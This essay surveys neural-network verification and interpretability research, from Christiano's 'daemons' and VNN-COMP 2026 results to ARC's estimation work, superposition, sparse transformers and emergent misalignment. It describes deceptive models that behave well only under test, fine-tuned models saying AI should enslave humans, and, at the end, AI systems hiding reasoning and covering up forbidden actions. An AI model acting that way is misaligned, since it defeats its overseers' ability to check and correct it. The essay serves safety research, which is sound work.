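Paul Christiano asked in 2018 whether making a system as small as possible might remove hidden goals. He was asking about circuits, fixed networks of logic gates in which each gate works once per run. A program can repeat one line a million times, but a circuit needs separate gates for each repetition, so its size measures the total amount of computation. microgpt has 200 lines of code, but training it takes more than a hundred million arithmetic operations, and a circuit for the same training would need gates for all of them.

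Christiano worried about "daemons", parts of a system that have goals of their own. Developers searching for a system that makes good predictions might select one containing a daemon that predicts well only because this keeps the system in use. If circumstances changed, the daemon might start giving predictions that served its own goals instead.

Intuitively, the smallest circuit that does a task should be free of daemons. A daemon has to work out the right answer and also consider whether giving it would serve its goals, which takes extra gates. If those gates could be removed without affecting the rest, a smaller circuit would do the same task, so the original was not the smallest. But this argument works only if the two calculations are separable, and they may not be, because the daemon's pursuit of its own goals might be what makes it solve the task.

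The same intuition is less reassuring for the shortest program. Christiano had argued earlier that a very short program could simulate a whole universe, whose inhabitants might work out that someone was using the program to make predictions, and try to manipulate those predictions. The simulation would add almost nothing to the program's length, but it would take an enormous amount of computation, so the equivalent circuit would be gigantic.

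Evan Hubinger argued in 2019 that even the smallest circuit that performs a task could be deceptive. If the task is varied enough, a circuit that searches for solutions as needed may be smaller than one that stores a solution for every case. The search could then find a deceptive solution, just as the developers' own search might. His argument assumes that such solutions exist and that the search would tend to select them.

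Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, questioned why the smallest circuit would search when it could recognise each case and use a stored solution. The answer depends on the number of cases. If each stored solution took 1,000 gates and a circuit that searched took 10 million, the circuit that stored solutions would be smaller for fewer than 10,000 cases. An AGI would probably face far more cases, which favours Hubinger, unless many of the stored solutions could share most of their gates.

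## Proving what a trained network will do

Gradient descent does not optimize for the smallest circuit or for one that people can check, so anyone who wants a guarantee has to work with whatever weights training produced. Researchers have built tools for this, most often to check whether a small change to an input can change the answer. For example, if a network labels a photo "stop sign", could changing the brightness of every pixel by less than 1% change the label?

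A definition in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers this question and most others like it. Let Φ be the network, X a set of inputs and S a set of forbidden outputs. A verifier tries to show that

for every x in X, Φ(x) is not in S.

Here X contains every version of the photo within the 1% limit, and S contains every output that gives some other label the highest score. The specification is short, but X has far too many members to test one by one.

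### Bounds and case splits

Many of these networks use a unit called a ReLU, which adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z. If z is positive, the unit is "on" and outputs z. Otherwise, it is "off" and outputs 0.

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two such units. The first outputs max(0, x), the second outputs max(0, −x), and the network's output y is their sum. Suppose y must stay below 1.5.

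The simplest method passes ranges through the layers. Each unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 and 2. That isn't enough to prove the requirement, because the calculation ignores that both units depend on the same x and can't both output 1.

Splitting into cases solves the problem. If x is positive or zero, the second unit is off and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit is off and y = −x, which is also at most 1. So the requirement always holds.

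A better bound makes the split unnecessary. When a ReLU's input z lies between −1 and 1, its output never exceeds (z + 1)/2, the straight line between the ends of its graph over that range. The two units therefore output at most (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2, which add up to 1 whatever x is. Modern verifiers carry bounds like these through the whole network and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

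A unit is undecided if its z could be positive for some inputs in X and negative for others. Each undecided unit doubles the number of cases, so 30 of them give 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion. A verifier seldom has to examine them all, because fixing one unit may decide others, as it did in the example, and a good bound can settle millions of cases at once.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that every known method can become impractically slow in the worst case. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, meaning that they never prove a false property but sometimes fail to prove a true one.

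Katz's team tested their method on 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has only 300 units, yet the proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. By 2026 the best verifier needed about two seconds for many of the same properties.

### The 2026 competition

That verifier, α,β-CROWN, won the competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It combines straight-line bounds with case splits and runs on graphics processors. The organisers set 3,618 questions about 553 networks. A verifier could answer each with a proof or a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the requirement. Eleven teams entered, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

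In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on seven sets of questions.

| Networks | Weights | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Power-grid predictors | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
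| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 20,000 times as many weights. But size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property it was given for VGG-16, yet it failed on 77 questions about transformers with less than a thousandth as many weights.

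The comparison is not entirely fair. Some of the VGG-16 questions allowed a change to just one pixel, which probably leaves most units decided. The verifiers also had an average of 20 minutes for each VGG-16 question, compared with 100 seconds for each transformer question, and the α,β-CROWN team, which supplied the transformers, had removed the images that were easy to settle. Transformers are still harder to verify because attention multiplies numbers together and turns scores into proportions, and straight-line bounds fit these operations less closely than they fit a ReLU. The team had already made the transformers shallow and narrow and replaced a standard component to make them easier to verify. These transformers label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

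Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. That result calls for some caution because, under the rules, a claimed proof counts unless another verifier produces a counterexample. ACT was penalized on ten other questions, and it proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

Network verifiers are large programs with bugs of their own, and unlike proof assistants, they usually don't produce proofs that a small program could check. Many also assume exact arithmetic, while the computer running the network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require a checkable proof for every claim of successful verification. Until then, anyone relying on such a claim has to trust the verifier too.

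### What the properties cover

Most of the questions concerned small changes to one input. The collision-avoidance properties instead cover ranges of aircraft positions and speeds. Other properties require a prediction to rise whenever a certain input rises, or a controller to bring a simulated drone back to a stable state.

The sentence classifiers were the most relevant to AI safety. One has to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is a robot, so that the chatbot can answer honestly. A larger language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, found the smallest 30-dimensional box containing the resulting points, and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

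The proof did not succeed for 61% of the boxes. Where it did, it covered the classifier but not the language model that produces the numbers. A rewording that nobody generated might also fall outside the box. The formal property is precise, but it is only a proxy for recognising the question however the user phrases it.

Even listing the possible inputs to a whole language model is impractical. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier treating the model as a black box may have to try them all. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens.

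One shortcut is to find an upper limit on how much each layer can magnify a change in its input, then multiply the limits. If each of 50 layers can at most double a change, the model can magnify it by at most 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, a limit too loose to be useful. Lowering the limits during training would stop attention from focusing sharply on one token, which many tasks require.

### Proofs that use an explanation

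The verifiers in the competition don't require an explanation of how a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an explanation would make a proof shorter. They trained 151 transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each has one layer and 8,320 weights, about twice as many as microgpt, and on average they are right 99.92% of the time.

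The theorem is that a transformer's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences is at least some number b. Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any transformer of this design. The second is a record of running that calculation on one transformer's weights. The second part is far longer, so the researchers measured proof length by the number of arithmetic operations in it.

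Examining the weights shows that the transformer gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. If a sequence contains 41, 40 and two much smaller numbers, 41 gets 77% of the attention and 40 gets nearly all the rest. The transformer then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers has little effect.

A brute-force proof uses none of this and runs the transformer on every sequence. The "cubic" proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. To cover the sequence 12, 7, 41, 30, it needs to check only sequences made from 41, 30 and 12 and sequences made from 41, 30 and 7. If the transformer gets all of those right, it must also get the original sequence right, so the proof only has to consider sequences with at most three different numbers.

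The researchers also devised 100 "sub-cubic" strategies, which avoid going through every set of three numbers. The table compares some of these strategies with the two longer proofs.

| Proof | Operations (rounded) | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, attention and direct path simplified | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
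| Sub-cubic, both simplified further | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

(The direct path is the route by which the last number affects the output without going through attention.)

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The saving would be even greater on longer sequences. With ten numbers instead of four, brute force would have to run 69 billion times as many sequences, while the cubic calculation would grow only about sixfold. But the cubic calculation also grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so for 100,000 tokens it would have to cover about 10¹⁵ combinations. This is why the researchers wanted sub-cubic proofs, even though those guarantee much less.

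Part of the loss comes from treating related quantities separately. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another part subtracts y, where y lies between 0 and 10, so the score never changes. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately uses y = 0 in the first part and y = 10 in the second, so it must allow for a drop of 10. The researchers reduced this loss by moving the predictable share of one part into the other before taking the worst case. Without that step, the basic sub-cubic guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

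Even the cubic guarantee is weak by safety standards. A typical transformer fails on about 13,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, but the proof guarantees only that it fails on no more than 790,000. Meeting a requirement like "less than one failure in a billion" would take a proof that the model never fails on this task, since even one failure in 16.8 million sequences exceeds that rate.

### Errors with no pattern

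The sub-cubic proofs also lost accuracy because the explanation was only approximately true. In the table of numbers that determines attention, one simple pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the table with that pattern alone introduces only a small error.

But the table is the product of several matrices, and multiplying them out is part of the work the researchers wanted to avoid. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

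Suppose a layer adds up 100 unrelated errors, each +1 or −1. They mostly cancel, so the size of the total is typically about 10. A proof that doesn't account for their signs has to use the worst case, which is 100. If each of five layers produced the same tenfold overestimate and these multiplied, the proof would overestimate the error by a factor of 10⁵.

Gross and colleagues call this compounding structureless error. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why the errors cancel, in which case interpretability could not produce a short proof. The guarantee tended to be better for transformers that the simple pattern described more accurately, but the relationship was loose (R² = 0.41 in the clearest group). They studied a toy task and left out the layers that hold most of the weights in an ordinary transformer, so the method may not work as well on a real language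 model.

Later work has moved away from strict guarantees about every input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends a finding about a single input to a bounded neighbourhood around it. Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had funded their project, has made this its main programme.

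### Estimating without a proof

ARC wants to calculate from a network's weights how often it will fail, without running it on examples. In 2025 it adopted the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling (*Competing with Sampling*). ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that whenever sampling can estimate something, reasoning from structure can estimate it at least as well with the same amount of computation. *Low probability estimation* suggests that this could also give "mechanistic interpretability" a formal definition.

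*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) explains the difference with an example from number theory. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of the numbers up to 2³⁰ and finds that 520 have an even number of prime factors. A pollster would estimate that 52% of all the numbers do. ARC's kind of estimate starts from a reason to expect half. It is adjusted for the 1,000 numbers checked but doesn't extrapolate from them to the rest, so it stays almost exactly at 50%.

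This is important for safety because a deceptive model would behave well whenever its developers tested it. Sampling is also unlikely to catch very rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in a billion conversations, a million test conversations will almost certainly miss it.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) develops such a method for simple networks of ReLU layers. The method tracks approximately how the values are distributed as they pass from layer to layer, whereas a verifier tracks the range of possible values. It starts with averages, variances and correlations, and adds finer corrections if there is computation to spare. For the 100 errors above, a variance calculation gives a typical total of 10 because it accounts for errors cancelling out, which a worst-case bound has to ignore.

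The researchers proved that for networks of fixed depth and large width n, their best method reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling does. The theorem covers polynomial units, but the experiments used ReLUs. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method outperformed sampling across a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of over 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

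These networks are untrained, with about 330,000 random weights. The method relies on most quantities in the network being nearly unrelated. That is true when the weights are random, but training works by creating relationships among those quantities.

### A network with 432 weights

ARC has also published *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of small trained networks, the largest of which has 1,408 weights. The family ARC has studied most takes a list of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest.

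For lists of two numbers, a network with 10 weights is enough. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions, and in each region the network only weighs one number against the other. It is always right in four of the regions. In the other two, it weighs the numbers equally to within about 1 part in 2,000, so it errs only when they are nearly the same. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

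ARC tests whether it fully understands a network by measuring, in bits, the coincidences that an explanation leaves unexplained. Each yes-or-no fact read off the weights adds one bit. The explanation of the 10-weight network totals about 40 bits, most of them for the near-equality in the last two regions. An explanation is complete if its total is no more than the amount of selection that training put into the weights, and ARC thinks this one is probably complete.

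| Numbers in the list | Weights | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Full |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

Checking region by region would not work for the 432-weight network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. ARC instead looked for meaningful units among the network's 16. One holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. Two more each compute the maximum with one earlier number left out, minus the latest number. A fifth computes the full maximum minus the latest number. Leaving a number out is a sensible way to find the second largest, since the maximum drops only if that number was the largest.

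Most of the other 11 units have dense connections to one another, and ARC could not turn its partial explanation into an estimate of accuracy as good as one from sampling. ARC would regard such an estimate as a major breakthrough. The approximations were part of the problem, as they were for Gross and colleagues, because their errors matter more as the units become more complex.

ARC used the same idea to build a network for this task by hand. It has 22 units and 726 weights, and is right 99% of the time. It is larger and more accurate than the trained network, but far easier to explain. So the trained network is hard to explain because of the solution that training found, not because of the task or the number of weights. People can write such a network to find the second-largest number in a list, but they don't know how to write one that can hold a conversation.

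### Pieces that cannot conspire

ARC's way of breaking down a network differs from dividing it into modules. The *Mike's-Eye View* post describes the aim as splitting a frightening object into "pieces that can't conspire against you". Finding each unit harmless on its own would not rule out deception, because deception would come from the way the units interact. Each piece therefore has to be simple and unrelated to the others. In the method for random networks, the pieces are terms in a calculation, and each term may involve many units.

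Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that no practical analysis of it reveals more than its outputs do. If a network's finished weights were scrambled this way, studying them would reveal no more than the network's outputs do. ARC's answer is to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

That would use the short source code as well as the weights. The post's example is AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned with no training data. A very short program is enough to specify it, but the only way to get the weights from that program is to repeat the training, and people would learn nothing new from doing so about what the weights do. ARC's tentative idea is to look for a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but quicker to run.

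The programme is a long way from its goal. ARC admits in the post that it doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. It has also spent little time on real data, as opposed to inputs drawn from a simple formula. ARC's public contest to improve its algorithms is also about random networks.

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, says in *Returning to ARC* that the plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so that if gradient descent can produce a capable network, a similar search can explain it. He thinks this is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before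 AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### What takes the place of lines of code

The number of weights in a trained network roughly determines how long a verifier takes to pass one set of bounds through the layers, and the number of undecided units determines how many times it might have to do so. If every case needs checking, doubling the weights doubles the work, while adding ten undecided units multiplies it by 1,024. The number of undecided units is therefore a better guide to verification time than the number of weights, although it too can overstate the work, since bounds often settle many cases together.

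One set of questions in the 2026 competition tests this directly. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided units. So two networks can behave identically but differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. The two best verifiers still answered all 120 questions in the set, but n2v, one of the weaker ones, answered only 33.

The number of undecided units depends partly on training. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained standard and wide versions of an image classifier using a method that makes networks easier to verify. He then gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images. For small changes to the images, it ran out of time on 658 images with the standard version and 1,433 with the wide one. For networks trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 134 and 132.

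The standard network trained for larger changes was easier to verify but less accurate. It labelled 57% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84% for the other. Its lower accuracy also accounts for some of the difference in timeouts, because an image that the network already labels wrongly is itself a counterexample. Still, the results suggest that developers can make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it, much as Cogent makes ordinary programs easier to verify by restricting the language. Shortening the training program would not have this effect.

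The range of inputs a requirement covers matters at least as much. If it covers only one photo and its near neighbours, many units are fixed on or off for all of those inputs. "Never manipulate the user" covers every possible conversation, so almost every unit could be either on or off. The length of the specification was a fairly good guide to proof difficulty within seL4, but it is a poor one here, because even a single inequality can be infeasible to prove if it has to hold for enough inputs.

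How much of the network people can explain also matters for proofs about all inputs. Gross and colleagues estimated how many free numbers each proof leaves unexplained. The brute-force proof leaves about a billion and the cubic proof about 16,000, which fits the difference in their lengths. But nobody can measure this for a new network until people have found the explanation.

### What AI can add

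AI systems have already made it easier to build verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to build Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months. It settled 3,108 questions in the main track, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and received no penalties. It finished ahead of several verifiers that research groups had developed over years.

But Vibecheck uses the same kinds of bounds and case splits as competing verifiers, and it proved 111 of the transformer properties, 12 fewer than α,β-CROWN. A well-written verifier gets through cases faster, but even a thousandfold speedup would let it handle only about ten more undecided units in the worst case, and a large network can have millions.

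AI systems have written millions of lines of proofs about ordinary software, but people had written those programs to be correct for reasons they could state. An AI system proving that a sorting function is correct can look for the invariant its programmer relied on. Nobody relies on such an invariant when training a network, and a short proof may not exist. If the only proofs are long, a better prover could only produce one sooner, and it might not finish at all.

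AI could help far more by finding explanations. Christiano reports that language models can do a growing share of ARC's technical work, and he is hiring someone to automate as much of it as possible. The 432-weight network is a convenient test of how well AI can find explanations, since anyone can download it and compare an explanation's estimate with the measured accuracy. Success would be evidence for his second bet, although a language model has billions of times as many weights.

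## Whether a trained network has parts that can be checked separately

A verifier that checks a network case by case has to analyze the whole network at once. If a trained network had something like modules, people could prove a property of each one and combine the proofs, as they do for programs with narrow interfaces.

Each layer of a transformer has two visible parts, an attention step followed by a block of units called neurons. Both read from a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and add their output to it. A model with 100 layers has 200 such parts, and each can read whatever the earlier ones wrote, so there are 19,900 possible connections between pairs. Programmers choose the length of the list, but training determines what its numbers mean. The source code doesn't record what one part may assume about another. In this respect a transformer is more like seL4, whose functions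 share data, than like a modular program.

### Superposition

A feature is something a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. A network would be easiest to inspect if each feature had its own number. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has numbers by representing each feature as a pattern across many numbers, called a direction, and letting the directions overlap.

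Three features can share two numbers if their directions are 120 degrees apart.

| Feature present | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later part of the network measures how strongly A is present by multiplying the two stored numbers by A's two numbers and adding the results. When only A is present, doing this for each feature gives 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, and a ReLU turns the negative values into 0. The network therefore makes no error when features occur one at a time. If A and B occur together, the stored numbers are 0.5 and 0.87, and A and B each read as 0.5 instead of 1.

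Someone who inspects only the first number and finds −0.5 can't tell whether B or C is present. Deleting that number to remove A would also damage B and C.

Larger networks could store far more features this way. A list of d numbers has room for only d directions at exact right angles, but vastly more at nearly right angles. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.01 when d is 10,000. If k other features are present, their overlaps partly cancel, leaving an error of about √(k/d). With 100 other features the error is about 0.1, which a network can tolerate. But a worst-case proof like those of Gross and colleagues would have to allow for an error of 1, as large as the signal, in case none of the overlaps cancel.

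### Are single neurons readable after all?

For years researchers thought superposition was why single neurons were so hard to interpret. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023 an OpenAI project that used a language model to explain neurons found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Much of the field began training a second network to separate the first one's features, and studied the second network instead.

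In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. He started the 2023 project and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He retrained the image model at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, and says that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main job, and about 7% have two related jobs.

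Cammarata attributes most of the remaining oddities to growth during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and how many of a neuron's weak responses one includes, so the rise from 1.7% partly reflects a change of measure.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) studied another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron responses in its specialised blocks, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. From the description alone, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire, although the passages that did not were random text, which made the test easier.

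A neuron that looks incoherent can still have a short, correct description. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in a Llama model that fires both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the model more likely to print "John", as part of the program name John the Ripper or as the name of the evangelist. When they looked at what neurons add to the output, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

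Linda Linsefors, an alignment researcher, offers a way to reconcile this with superposition. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), she expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, the neurons may be readable while the residual stream, which carries information between them, is still tangled, as if people could read a program's modules but not the interfaces between them.

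There are many neurons to check, whatever they mean. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token if its loss may rise by at most 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families without specialised blocks, by a factor of between 1.4 and 6.1.

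These are also averages over ordinary text, and a 2.9% rise in average loss could hide a complete change of behaviour on one prompt in a million. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether Goodfire's results would hold for jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model first encounters in the prompt. A safety guarantee would be most useful for these inputs.

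Neurons that people can interpret aren't necessarily separable either. Shone and Dunlap found that people usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so people can follow how the model recalls it, but they can't verify that the fact is stored in only one neuron.

### Narrow training with broad effects

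One test of modularity is to change a network's behaviour in one area and see what else changes. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (gave the finished model further training) on 6,000 coding examples. In each, the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and did not tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

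The fine-tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The effect almost disappeared when the training examples kept the same insecure code but had the users request it for a computer-security class.

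Later that year, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect without using code. They trained open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights.

If a network had one module for coding and another for its attitude to people, training on code should have left the second unchanged. But the result doesn't prove that networks have no modules, because coding and conversation might both rely on a shared component that determines how helpful or harmful the assistant is. Training might have changed that component because this was an easy way to fit the examples.

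Some later evidence favours this explanation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that it had shifted in fairly similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated evaluation questions. The misalignment was broad but uneven, and the model's activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment, with those of the original models and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had.

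A shared component is easier to find than damage scattered across the network, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in these models. But a shared component makes separate checking harder, as shared data did in seL4, where a small change to the code could mean reworking a much larger share of the proof. If someone had proved that GPT-4o never recommends violence in conversation, nobody could rely on that proof after the model was trained on 6,000 examples of bad code, and it would have to be redone for the new weights.

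This also makes it harder to read a system's goals separately from its knowledge. A commenter on Byrnes's post hoped to find beliefs and values stored separately inside a trained network, as they are in AIXI, and then to replace the values by hand. To do that safely, people would need to know everything else that depends on the part they replace.

### Training a network to have fewer connections

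Nothing in ordinary training favors separable parts, so researchers at OpenAI tried to force networks to develop them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in an ordinary transformer of width 10,000 has 20,000 connections to the residual stream. In the sparse models, each neuron has only a few, which makes it hard for the network to spread one concept over many neurons.

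They then gave each model 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could do the task while the rest of the network stayed frozen at its average values. The circuits in sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another records whether it is single or double. Ten layers later, an attention step finds the position the first neuron marked, copies the value the second neuron recorded there, and so predicts the right closing mark.

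This circuit is about as close to a module as anyone has found in a trained language model. Keeping only the circuit preserved the model's performance on the task, and removing it severely damaged that performance. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9 of them. To prove that the circuit always works, someone would still have to rule out interference through the other 32, but that is few enough for a person to go through.

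Understanding a circuit can also reveal that it is faulty. One model decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and comparing the average with a threshold. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would get long nested lists wrong, and it did, an error that a sampled test of short lists would have missed. Long nested lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

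The researchers worked out three circuits by hand, which took about a day each. They chose three that looked simple. Some of the nodes turned out to have other meanings elsewhere in the training data.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, dropped the restriction to chosen tasks and asked whether single weights make sense across all the training text. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python rule for when the weight matters. The rule passed if it applied to no more than half of the text, if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and if restoring the weight only everywhere else undid at most 25%.

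| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so the difference between 9.6% and 1.5% is good evidence that sparsity helps. But even in the best model, 85% of the sampled nonzero weights had no reliable rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does or how it combines with other weights.

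Sparse networks perform worse than ordinary ones with the same total number of weights. Increasing a sparse network's total weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed made it more capable and easier to interpret. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 56,000 weights for every nonzero weight in a sparse model with 50 million of them. The researchers describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to match the best models.

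Researchers have tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translators between the two at every layer, so that people could study the sparse model instead of the ordinary one. The results are preliminary. A proof about the sparse model would apply to the ordinary one only if someone also proved a limit on the translators' errors.

### Many small models that vote

Developers could combine many models that are each simple enough to understand, instead of trying to understand one large network. An ensemble combines models by taking a vote among them. In 2025 Shahaf Bassan and colleagues studied mathematically how hard it is to explain an ensemble's decisions, for example by finding which facts about a loan applicant guarantee a refusal regardless of the others.

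Bassan and colleagues found that the difficulty of explaining an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are combined, depends on the kind of model and how many are combined. A decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, is easy to explain. A few trees are also manageable because they can be merged into one. Merging three trees with 20 outcomes each gives a tree with at most 8,000 outcomes, but merging thirty could give one with about 10³⁹. The researchers proved that explaining large ensembles is intractable in the worst case, even if every member is tiny.

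Linear models, which add up weighted facts and compare the total with a threshold, are worse. Even a small fixed number of them can be intractable to check together. Suppose three models vote, each simple enough to understand in a minute. One votes yes if the total is at least T, another votes yes if it is at most T, and the third always votes no. The majority says yes only when the total is exactly T. Checking whether that can ever happen requires finding out whether some of the weights add up to exactly T, and every known method for doing this can become impractically slow when the numbers are long.

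These are worst-case results, so a particular ensemble may still be easy to explain, especially if its designers planned for it. But they show that interpretable parts do not guarantee an interpretable system, even though an ensemble's parts interact only through a vote, which is far simpler than the residual stream.

### Translating activity into text

Some leading interpretability teams no longer make it their main goal to break networks down completely into parts they can understand. Anthropic's team used to concentrate on this, but a full account has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Lewis Smith and seven co-authors, announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

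Part of the reason is urgency. Developers have caught some misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes down, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AI systems have also tried to cover up actions their developers had forbidden, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models during these attempts.

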